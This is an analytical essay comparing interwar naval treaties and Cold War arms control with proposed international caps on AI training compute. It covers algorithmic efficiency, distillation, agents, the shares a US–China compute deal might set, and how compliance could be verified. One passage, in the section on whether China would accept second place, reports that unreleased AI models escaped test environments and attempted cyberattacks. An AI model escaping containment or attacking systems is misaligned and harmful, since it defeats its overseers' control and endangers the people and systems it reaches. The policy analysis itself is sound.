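At the threefold rate, the ban's threshold would have to fall below 10²² FLOP after a little over four years. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires no monitoring of runs that small. By the fifth year, the ban would have to cover a run that 16 H100s could finish in three days. The thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest drafts amounts to only about six years of progress at this rate.

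The evidence behind all these rates is thin. Developers often don't publish how much computation they use, and as models improve, benchmarks quickly become too easy to compare them. Ho says one of his papers assumed that every company had equally good methods, which may have made progress look as much as nine times too fast. But the existing estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions.

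Some algorithmic gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress to a few changes that help large runs much more than small ones. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which language models now use. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over ten years may have been only twentyfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

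A ban on large runs might therefore slow the progress that undermines it. Ho estimates that these results imply a rate of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, which would be a 55-fold gain in five years. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and did not account for better data. Threefold a year is a reasonable rate to plan with, though it is more likely too low than too high.

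Even a limit that loosens this fast would slow AI considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, effective computation grows fifteenfold a year, or about 760,000-fold over five years. Under a fixed limit, it would grow 243-fold over the same period.

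Warships improved far more slowly for their weight. Between Nelson in 1927 and the second Washington in 1941, engine power per ton rose about 2.4-fold, or 6 to 7 percent a year, while the number of heavy guns per ton barely changed. Engine power is only part of a ship's fighting value, but even at that rate a 243-fold gain would take more than eighty years. A navy also had to build a new ship, and retire an old one, to get most of the benefit. A better algorithm works on chips a company already has, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares its effect to owning more chips.

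### More computing at the time of use

A limit on training does not cover the computing power used after a model is finished. Developers can then get better results by letting the model work longer on each problem, as they do with "reasoning" models. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines training only as changes to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Longer reasoning and better instructions fall outside that definition because they leave the parameters unchanged.

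The October survey cites an estimate that developers who use ten to a hundred times as much computing power to train a model can then run it with roughly a tenth as much. If the reverse is also true, a developer at the training limit could make up for a tenfold to hundredfold shortfall in training by using ten times as much computing power on each answer. This trade probably has limits, but even a limited one would weaken the ban.

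Governments could add a separate quota for running models, as the London treaty added one for cruisers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that if dangerous results required a lot of computing at the time of use, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. However, OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users, so a tight quota would restrict ordinary services that the drafts try to protect.

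A limit on computing power would also miss small users. Barnett writes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but that a few chips can run it afterwards. If a dangerous model already exists, governments would have to watch very small clusters, which is why Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, wants to stop such models from being trained at all.

### Large numbers of agents

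A company can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. Many of these copies now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Ten thousand agents may accomplish far more than one, but a limit on training compute would count their shared training only once.

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, measures how many coding agents a system can run at once per megawatt of power while keeping them acceptably fast. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports about 61,400 agents per megawatt for Nvidia's GB300 system and 2,600 for its older H200. Ten megawatts of GB300 systems could run roughly 600,000 agents.

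Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A November entry reported that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The same computing power could therefore support about three-quarters more agents, an increase that a ceiling measured in H100-equivalents would have missed.

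Better software adds to the gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that if the supply of computing stopped growing, the efficiency of running AI models would determine how fast AI labour could grow. If that efficiency improved at the survey's rate of 3.2-fold a year, a company with a fixed number of chips could more than triple its output each year at a given level of difficulty.

A quota on agents would need a definition of one agent, and the number a chip can run depends on the model, the task and the speed that users will accept. A ceiling on all the AI chips each party uses is more practical. It would cover both training and agents, and like a tonnage quota it would force a party to choose between a few large projects and many small ones. However, a party could still run more agents under the same ceiling as chips and software improved.

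Adding agents doesn't increase power proportionally. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress could stall because it is hard to divide up their work and combine the results. This weakens the case for counting agents one by one, though it hardly justifies leaving them out.

### Learning from another model

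Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method known as distillation. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model BERT's abilities with about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. A limit that counted only DistilBERT's own training would miss nearly all the computation used to produce it.

A counting rule might help here, though a new quota would not help much. START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each missile type, and an AI treaty could similarly count the compute used to train a larger model toward any smaller model distilled from it. DistilBERT would then count as 103 percent of BERT's training compute instead of 3 percent. But with this rule, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would make it illegal to distil any of the 50 to 100 models that were already above that line in 2025, however small the result.

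Inspectors could apply such a rule to runs above 10²² FLOP, because Scher and colleagues would require developers to submit their training data and code for review. Smaller runs would escape the rule, so if DistilBERT's ratio held for newer models, a developer could distil any model that took less than about 3 × 10²³ FLOP without needing approval. That ratio comes from one small, early model, so it is only a rough guide.

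### Better data and algorithms

Data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He doubts that the differences in their design can explain so large a gain. Developers now filter web text, generate artificial examples and build practice tasks for models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such work.

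A quota on data would have no obvious unit to count. Regulators could measure the amount of text in a data set, but a smaller, better-chosen set may produce a better model. Algorithms would be even harder to limit, since an idea has no size and is very easy to copy. In 1930, by contrast, the naval powers could extend their quotas to cruisers, destroyers and submarines because all of these could be measured in tons.

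A treaty could instead regulate methods. Scher and colleagues would allow only techniques on an approved list in monitored runs, a rule closer to the 1922 ban on fitting bigger guns during a refit than to a quota. With such a list, inspectors could catch a new method before it was widely used in large runs. That could matter because progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer cut the computation needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

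### Lowering the limit

Both of the main drafts allow limits to be changed, because a fixed number will go out of date. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly review the limit. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's computing thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. They would give models a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier results with less computation. Because such tests are imprecise, they also want a large safety margin.

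Thirty days is fast enough for ordinary progress, since efficiency that triples each year improves by about 9 percent in that time. The veto is a bigger problem, because the country that gains most from runs just below the current limit has the most reason to block a lower one. The naval powers took eight years to extend their tonnage quotas to cruisers. If an AI limit went uncorrected for that long, it would loosen about 6,600-fold at the same rate of progress.

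The parties could avoid repeated votes by agreeing on yearly cuts in advance, as SALT II did for launchers and bombers. But they would have to guess the rate of progress. If they planned for threefold progress a year and the actual rate was tenfold, the limit would be about 400 times too loose after five years. If the rate was twofold, the limit would be nearly eight times too strict, and companies would have good reason to complain.

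Lower limits also bring more people under the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but smaller ones quickly become much harder to find. If the 16-chip threshold fell to match a threefold yearly gain, it would be about a fifteenth of one H100 after five years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous enough to need monitoring. They doubt that governments could monitor them and are sure that trying would be wrong.

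### Restricting research

To avoid such low limits, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI more efficient. Their draft covers better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited, and the parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Researchers could still develop AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, provided the work didn't make general-purpose systems more capable.

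No naval ceiling required limits on research. The Washington treaty left engineers free to develop better engines, steel and rangefinders, and the navies used the results in their next ships. The closer precedent for such limits is secrecy about nuclear weapons. Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, American law has treated information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this is compatible with freedom of speech.

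Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and their figures suggest it would be hard to enforce. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions know the basics. The draft proposes interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside some organizations, but a few people with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI could still escape notice.

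Barnett argues that rules for human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Epoch AI estimated that by October 2026, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A treaty that tracked only people would already miss some of the work, though this doesn't mean the agents could replace the researchers.

Barnett nevertheless thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Daley concludes more modestly that training compute is sensible to monitor in the near term but is not a permanent stand-in for ability. The arithmetic supports Daley's view, because without restrictions on research, a limit on training could hold AI back for a few years but would need frequent and increasingly intrusive cuts to last much longer.

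### What changes under a share cap

Unlike the drafts' limits on single runs, a share cap would have to count all the computing power an actor controls. It would also need an estimate of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, puts that at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Using 15 million as the total gives these rough shares for the end of 2025:

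| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Approximate share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 12% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 7% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4% |

None of these developers would have exceeded a cap of one-fifth. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind, about 2.5 million, is only 17 percent. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both trends continued, OpenAI would pass one-fifth in about two years.

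The effect of a cap also depends on whether it limits the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A cap on ownership would barely affect them, while Google would have to count chips it rents out to competitors. A cap on use would let a cloud company own as many chips as it liked and keep the power to cut off its customers. A workable rule would probably need to limit both ownership and use.

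General progress in algorithms is less of a problem for a share cap. If everyone's methods become three times as efficient, nobody's share of effective computing power changes. Private progress is more serious. Suppose an actor has a fraction *s* of the world's computing power and methods *k* times as efficient as everyone else's. Its effective share is then

*sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

An actor with a fifth of the world's chips and a threefold advantage in algorithmic efficiency, about a year's lead if efficiency triples annually, would have 43 percent of the world's effective computing power. With a tenfold advantage, it would have 71 percent.

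Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to publish more efficient training methods, because each one weakens the limit on training. A share cap calls for the opposite policy, since publishing such methods would bring *k* closer to 1 and leave the leader with little more than its share of the chips.

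## How each party's share was set

Whatever an AI agreement counted, its parties would have to decide how much of it each could have. The naval powers accepted unequal ceilings in 1922, and Japan came to resent its share. The United States and the Soviet Union also started with unequal ceilings, in 1972, but soon replaced them with equal ones.

### Hughes's opening offer

Charles Evans Hughes told the Washington conference that the ceilings should follow existing naval strength. He then named the ships that each of the three largest navies should give up. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) compares his offer with the final result:

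| | Tons to give up in Hughes's offer | Tons given up under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 583,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 |

The United States gave up less than it appeared to. About 618,000 of the 846,000 tons it offered to scrap were in 15 unfinished ships, and Congress was growing reluctant to pay for them. Senator William Borah had tried to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's funds, and his resolution had pushed President Harding into calling the conference. Hughes may have traded away ships that the United States would never have finished.

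A month before the Washington Naval Conference, President Harding told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, but that the United States would race them to build warships if they refused to agree. While Chancellor of the Exchequer, Austen Chamberlain had little doubt that the Americans would win such a race (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*). The British economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, and Britain settled for equality with the United States even though it had the larger finished fleet.

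"Existing strength" also depended on what to do about unfinished ships. The approximate tonnages in Hughes's lists give three different answers for Japan:

| Ships counted | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and unfinished, at full weight | 1,346,000 | 749,000 | 56 |
| Finished only, without Mutsu | 728,000 | 460,000 | 63 |
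| Finished only, with Mutsu | 728,000 | 493,000 | 68 |

The American delegation gave unfinished ships credit for the work already done. By that method, Japan had between 56 and 63 percent of American tonnage. Hughes proposed 60 percent. Japan wanted 70, and could get close to it by counting only finished ships and including the new battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had listed as unfinished.

In the end Japan kept Mutsu and gave up an older ship, and the United States and Britain each got two more new ships in return. The negotiators preserved the ratio by setting the American and Japanese ceilings 5 percent above Hughes's figures.

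It probably also helped that Hughes announced the plan without warning and proposed an immediate stop to shipbuilding, so no navy had time to enlarge its fleet before the count. If a government openly proposed dividing AI chips according to current holdings, everyone would have a reason to buy more before the count.

### Why Japan wanted 70 percent

The 70 percent goal dated from Japan's defence plan of 1907, according to The Japan Society's review of a history by Sadao Asada. Japanese planners expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan. They assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defending one. A 10:7 ratio would make the American fleet 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just below that threshold, while a 10:6 ratio would make it 1.67 times as strong.

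The break-even point was therefore two-thirds, and 70 percent gave Japan a small margin. To face equal numbers in the main battle, Japan would have had to sink or disable 30 percent of the American battleships during their crossing if the ratio was 10:7, and 40 percent if it was 10:6.

The rule that an attacking fleet needed one and a half times the defender's strength was a planning assumption, and nobody knew how well it would hold for modern fleets. If both navies believed it, no ratio could satisfy both, because any ratio that made Japan safe from an American attack would also leave the United States too weak to relieve the Philippines, which it then governed.

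Hughes would not move from 60 percent. Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and senior delegate, asked the admirals in Tokyo what to do. Costlow recounts that they considered 70 percent mandatory but replied that the conference had to succeed. If the talks failed, an even fiercer building race would follow, and Japan could not match American numbers. They reluctantly accepted a lower ratio.

American code-breakers were reading the Japanese delegation's cables. A November 28 cable instructed the delegates to fall back to 65 percent if necessary and then, as a last resort, to 60 percent with a freeze on Pacific bases. Knowing this must have made it easier for Hughes to hold out, though it probably did not decide the outcome. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history, the cables confirmed what press reports from Tokyo had already suggested.

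### The freeze on Pacific bases

Kato Tomosaburo asked for a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases in return for accepting 60 percent. Article XIX of the treaty barred the United States from building them in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several of its outlying islands. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

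The planners' rule gives a rough idea of what this was worth to Japan. If the American fleet reached the western Pacific with only 90 percent of its strength, it would be 1.5 times as strong as the Japanese fleet instead of 1.67 times. If it arrived with 86 percent, Japan would be about as well off at 60 percent as at 70 percent against a fleet at full strength. A fleet crossing thousands of miles, with no well-equipped base at the far end, could plausibly lose that much to breakdowns, fuel shortages and submarines.

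The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted in Arms Control Wonk, concluded that the treaty protected the home territories of both countries. Japan was too weak to invade the eastern Pacific, and the United States would find it extremely difficult to operate in the western Pacific. But the US Navy could no longer count on defending American possessions there.

Britain and Japan also gave up their alliance, which had made American officials suspect collusion. Under the quotas, the two together would have had 840,000 tons of capital ships, 1.6 times the American total. The United States probably would not have accepted the 5:5:3 ratio while Britain and Japan might have fought on the same side.

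### The argument between the two Katos

Kato Tomosaburo had designed Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but he knew the country couldn't afford it. He told colleagues that since Japan was far weaker than Britain and the United States, it would gain by holding them to a 10:10:6 ratio. He expected the gap to widen without a treaty.

Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, is often quoted as also arguing that the ratio was a good bargain because it restricted the other side. His record was mixed, though. The U.S. Naval Institute history lists him among the hardliners in Japan's delegation to the 1930 London conference.

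Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who was not related to the navy minister, drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. He argued that a country that could build so quickly in wartime needed fewer ships in peacetime, so Japan should have a higher ratio. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, witnesses saw him in tears, shouting that war with America had begun.

The navy minister had the better argument about the immediate choice, because refusing a 60 percent ratio would not have given Japan 70 percent. But Kato Kanji had noticed that the ratio limited warships but not shipyards, steelworks or money, so the United States kept most of its ability to outbuild Japan later. A cap on AI chips in use would similarly favour whichever country could make new chips fastest if the agreement ended.

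Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister but died in 1923, leaving the treaty's supporters in the navy without their strongest leader. Costlow cites Asada's finding that Japan's defence policy had by then come to treat the United States as an "inevitable" enemy rather than a "hypothetical" one. This change came just as the treaty left both fleets too weak to attack across the Pacific.

### French and Italian parity

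Italy would accept almost any ceiling, as long as France had the same one. France first asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships, twice what it finally got, and gave way only after Hughes appealed directly to its premier, Aristide Briand.

Equal tonnage suited Italy much better than France. Italy could keep its whole fleet in the Mediterranean, whereas France also had an Atlantic coast and a large overseas empire to protect. If France kept even a third of its 175,000 tons elsewhere, Italy would have 50% more tonnage than France in the Mediterranean. In 1930 France refused to extend parity to cruisers and other smaller ships, and Italy would accept nothing less, so both stayed out of the new tonnage ceilings. An equal ceiling can cause as much resentment as an unequal one when one party thinks it needs more than the other.

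### From 60 percent to equality

Kato Kanji, chief of the naval staff by the time of the London conference, campaigned publicly for Japan to have 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships. Senator David Reed and Ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira worked out a compromise that gave Japan 69.75 percent overall but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers, the ships its navy cared about most.

The negotiators made Japan's heavy cruiser limit easier to accept by delaying American construction. The United States would not complete its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so in 1935 Japan would still have 72 percent of American heavy cruiser tonnage. The ratio would then fall each year. This helped Japan's civilian leaders sign, but Japan's position would be getting worse just as the next conference opened.

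Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that refusing the compromise could start a race Japan would lose. Emperor Hirohito backed him, and Kato Kanji had to give in. The dispute caused a fistfight within the Japanese delegation. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won approval in Tokyo for the treaty, an attacker shot him, and he died of the wound the following year. Kato Kanji's allies gradually pushed the treaty's supporters out of influential navy posts.

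By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for all three main navies, and in December it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The United States and Britain refused the common limit, which would have given Japan clear superiority in its own waters because the American and British navies also had other oceans to guard.

Wounded pride was only part of the reason for this change. Maurer and Maurer write that Japan's naval leaders no longer believed the late Kato Tomosaburo's warning about American shipyards. They now thought American wealth would matter little if politicians there wouldn't spend it on ships. They had some evidence, because Congress had left the navy below its treaty limits for years. As late as 1936, the United States did not plan to reach full treaty strength until 1942.

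### SALT I and the Jackson amendment

In SALT I, the United States accepted the lower limit, about 73 percent as many missile launchers as the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration pointed out that the United States had more than twice as many warheads and several times as many heavy bombers. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, also told Congress that the United States had no programme that could have added launchers during the agreement's five years, while the Soviet Union was building them steadily, so the gap would have grown without the freeze.

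Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected that the American advantages might not last, since the Soviet Union could put several warheads on its larger missiles. In September 1972 Congress attached his amendment to its approval of SALT I, asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on intercontinental forces for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The amendment did not change SALT I, but later negotiators knew from it that the Senate would probably reject unequal numbers.

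At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on the equal ceilings that later went into SALT II. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for extra weapons to offset American aircraft based in Europe and the British and French nuclear forces. The United States in turn let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles of a kind that SALT II barred the Americans from deploying, and the two forces still differed a great deal within the equal totals.

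Equal totals proved easier to defend at home. START I and New START used them too, and neither government had to explain why it had accepted a lower limit than the other. Equal totals have been much less useful with China. An equal ceiling at New START's level of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal of about 600 warheads, while any ratio based on present arsenals would formally place China in an inferior position. Maurer and Maurer expect China to refuse real limits until it has caught up.

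If each of three rivals insists on matching the other two combined, their demands can all be met only if every arsenal is zero. The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance removed that difficulty in 1922.

### When a party accepts its share

A government accepts a share if the deal leaves it better off than it expects to be without one. Suppose the weaker of two rivals would end an unrestricted race with a fraction *p* of their combined strength. Let *a* be what the weaker party gains by avoiding the race, and *b* what the stronger party gains, both measured in the same units as the shares. The weaker party's share must then satisfy

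*p* − *a* ≤ share ≤ *p* + *b*

The weaker party prefers to race if its share falls below this range, and the stronger party prefers to race if the weaker party's share rises above it. Current stocks matter only through their effect on *p*, so factories matter more than existing fleets.

The 60 percent ratio gave Japan 37.5 percent of the combined American and Japanese tonnage, and 70 percent would have given it about 41. If both governments expected a race to leave Japan with a third of the total, and each considered avoiding the race worth five percentage points, both would have accepted any share from about 28 to 38 percent. That range just includes the share Japan got at 60 percent but excludes the share it would have had at 70. The one-third and five-point figures are invented, but they show how Japan could sincerely want 70 percent and still be right to accept 60.

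The two sides may also disagree about *p*. If the weaker party's estimate is higher than the stronger party's by more than *a* + *b*, no share will satisfy both. This fairly describes the mid-1930s, when Japanese admirals doubted that the United States would build, while American and British leaders were confident of winning any race.

SALT I also fits the condition, because Kissinger defended its ceilings by comparing them with the number of launchers each side would have had without the agreement. But the condition leaves out status. Japan's admirals and Jackson's supporters objected to a lower limit than the other side's partly because it implied lower status, regardless of its military effect.

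### American and Chinese computing power

AI computing power is now divided far more unevenly than naval tonnage was. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is roughly seven to one, the same figure Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Written as a naval ratio, seven to one is about 10:1.4, compared with Japan's 10:6.

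The gap seems to be widening. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported Epoch AI's estimate that the United States acquired 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. The article also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 percent by number, well above its share by performance, because many of its chips are weaker. China would therefore have good reason to prefer a ceiling on the number of chips to one on total performance, measured in H100-equivalents.

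China's ability to build more looks weak for now:

- Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. The figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.
- Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.
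- China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.
- Smugglers may have supplied around a third of the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

Chips smuggled into China would complicate any division based on present holdings. If they counted, China would have to admit to having them and the United States would have to reward their purchase. If they didn't, China would start with a ceiling below what it already uses.

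Other measures favour China more. The Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, notes that China has several times the electricity generating capacity of the United States and produces more science and engineering PhDs. If electricity became scarcer than chips, China's prospects in a race would improve. According to Wang, its best models are only six to nine months behind. Shares based on what models can do would look much more equal than shares based on chips, so the choice of unit would largely determine the ratio.

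Even a ratio as unequal as Japan's 10:6 would require enormous changes. The United States would have to give up about 77 percent of its computing power if China's stayed the same. Alternatively, China could more than quadruple its computing power while the American total stayed fixed. A deal between only these two countries would also leave out the 18 percent of computing power located elsewhere, which is nearly twice China's share.

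### Whether China would accept second place

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI after unreleased models escaped from test environments and attempted cyberattacks. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) examines how the United States could get China to slow down too. It argues that China will not agree to a pace that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", most obviously by further restricting China's access to chips, and use that threat to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

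In the bargaining condition, the threat lowers *p*, as Harding's talk of a race did for Britain and Japan. But such a threat needs to come with a believable promise of relief in return for agreement. If Chinese leaders expect the chip controls to continue whatever they sign, they gain nothing by agreeing. The controls are also already tight, so offering to relax them may achieve more in a negotiation than threatening to tighten them.

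On the production figures alone, China has at least as much reason to accept a low ceiling as Kato Tomosaburo had. It might still refuse, partly because the division would be permanent. Export controls depend on American politics and allied suppliers, and Chinese leaders may expect to make competitive chips eventually. If so, they would prefer a short agreement, or one whose ratio moved in their favour over time, to a fixed division based on their weakest years.

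Once a share is small enough, its value may also drop sharply. Japan believed that about two-thirds of American naval strength would keep it safe, and the freeze on bases let it manage with somewhat less. Nobody has worked out a comparable threshold for AI. Parrack argues that a nine-to-one advantage would let the United States field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. A planner in Beijing could infer that it would also let the United States field several attackers against every Chinese defender. If a conflict would go that way, 12 percent of the two countries' computing power might protect China hardly better than 6 percent, and China would have little reason to agree to either share.

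The nuclear record supports some people's view that a lasting deal needs near-equality, since serious talks on strategic weapons began only as the Soviet Union caught up, and the ceilings soon became equal. Anthropic takes almost the opposite view in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that the United States and its allies should protect their lead in computing power and that China is most likely to engage on safety if they do. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from that policy, but Maurer and Maurer read the naval record similarly, arguing that Britain and Japan came to negotiate because they feared American shipyards.

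The Washington treaty shows that unequal rivals can sign a deal. It is weaker evidence that they will keep one, because Japan, the junior partner, accepted its share based on a forecast that its next generation of leaders rejected.

### What the leader would give up

A large lead also makes the stronger party less willing to share. At 72 to 10, China has about 12 percent of the two countries' combined computing power. If an unrestricted race would leave that division unchanged, the United States would accept equality only if avoiding the race were worth at least 38 percentage points to it. Even giving China the 37.5 percent share that Japan had would require about 25 points. Saving money could hardly justify that concession, but a serious danger of losing control of AI might, since each country would give up almost any share to avoid a race that both expected to end in disaster.

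A slowdown requires the leader to give up much less than a cap does, which may explain why American proposals favour it. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research only 1.9 times as fast because research is hard to divide among many workers. The United States could therefore slow its research considerably and still keep up with China.

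Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research, the most an equal ceiling allows. The United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, and China would have 0.5, a ratio of seventeen to one.

Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China and preserve the American lead (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). The article reflects an official line, but Parrack's figures make the suspicion reasonable. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor describes raising the long American-Soviet effort at nuclear coordination with a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Arms control did not bring down the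 Soviet Union, but the Chinese may find the precedent less reassuring than Americans do.

The United States could offer China something other than a larger share, as it did in 1922 when it promised Japan that it would not further fortify its Pacific bases. The obvious options are access to better chips and an end to some export controls. Unlike the promise not to build, either would strengthen China even if it later left the agreement.

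### Companies as capped parties

The naval treaties divided tonnage among the governments that owned the ships. A ceiling on American computing power would fall mainly on a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The US government could agree to a national ceiling, but it would then have to divide the total among competing companies, which could use their lawyers and lobbyists to contest their shares.

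Dividing a cap on AI chips according to present holdings, as Hughes did with fleets, would reward the companies that had bought the most chips and shut out new companies. Auctioning the quotas would favour the richest bidders, probably the same companies. Equal quotas would be fairer to newcomers, but they would encourage owners to split into several firms to get more quotas. Navies could not gain a second quota by splitting their fleets.

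A share cap on each company would raise these problems even without a treaty between states. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI. Under a cap of one-fifth on ownership, it would have to sell about 1 million of them, or destroy about 1.25 million, because destroying chips also shrinks the world total. But Epoch AI guesses that Google's own AI lab uses only about half of the company's computing power, with much of the rest going to cloud customers and to services such as video recommendations. A sale could therefore reduce Google's power over its customers without slowing its research.

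The bargaining condition also works differently for companies, because a government can cap a firm without its consent. The firm's consent therefore matters less than the government's willingness to act, which depends on what foreign rivals do. A country that capped its largest AI companies while others left theirs alone would reduce its share of the world's computing power, much as scrapping battleships without a treaty would have reduced its share of naval tonnage.

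## How compliance was checked

From 1922, the naval powers relied on each other's word and their own spies to tell whether rivals were keeping to the limits. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites from 1972, and two decades later they agreed to let inspectors count warheads inside each other's missile bases.

### Notices and naval attachés

The Washington treaty provided for no inspectors. Under the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, a government that was replacing a capital ship or carrier had to tell the other four:

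- which old ships it was replacing
- when it authorized the new ship
- when it laid the keel
- what the new ship would weigh and measure
- when it finished the ship, and what the ship weighed and measured by then

Before the London treaty of 1930, a government could build a cruiser for its own navy without reporting it. The treaty required notices for cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators of any naval treaty had considered an inspection body. Britain and the United States had already rejected international inspection at the 1919 Versailles peace talks. France favoured it but had much less influence over the naval treaties.

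The navies apparently expected to check on each other through their attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad. According to CIMSEC, a maritime security centre, American attachés in Tokyo got information from Japanese friends, foreign engineers and travellers who had passed through sensitive areas. They also traded for more with French or Chinese intelligence. That account concerns the treaty negotiations, but any evidence of later cheating would have had to come from much the same people.

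The notices were useful even without inspections. A battleship took about three years to build, so an honest report of the keel date gave rivals time to respond. The Second London treaty of 1936 went further by requiring each party to report its building programme every year in confidence, and to give a new ship's tonnage, guns and speed at least four months before laying the keel. Greece and Turkey had fleets too different for a ratio, so in 1930 they relied on notices alone, promising each other six months' warning of any new warship.

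The attachés' governments rarely complained that they knew too little, except about a group of Pacific islands that Japan had promised not to fortify. Japan let no naval observers and few civilians visit the islands, and American officers became convinced that it was secretly building bases there. Officers who had once scorned inspections came to want them. The agency's study found nothing in Japanese records to support the charge, and inspectors might have cleared Japan of it. Instead, the suspicion helped persuade Americans that Japan would not honour any treaty.

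### Ships declared too light

At least three navies had ships that were much heavier than they declared, so the same study was wrong about tonnage when it concluded that governments had honoured the naval treaties.

| Ships | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
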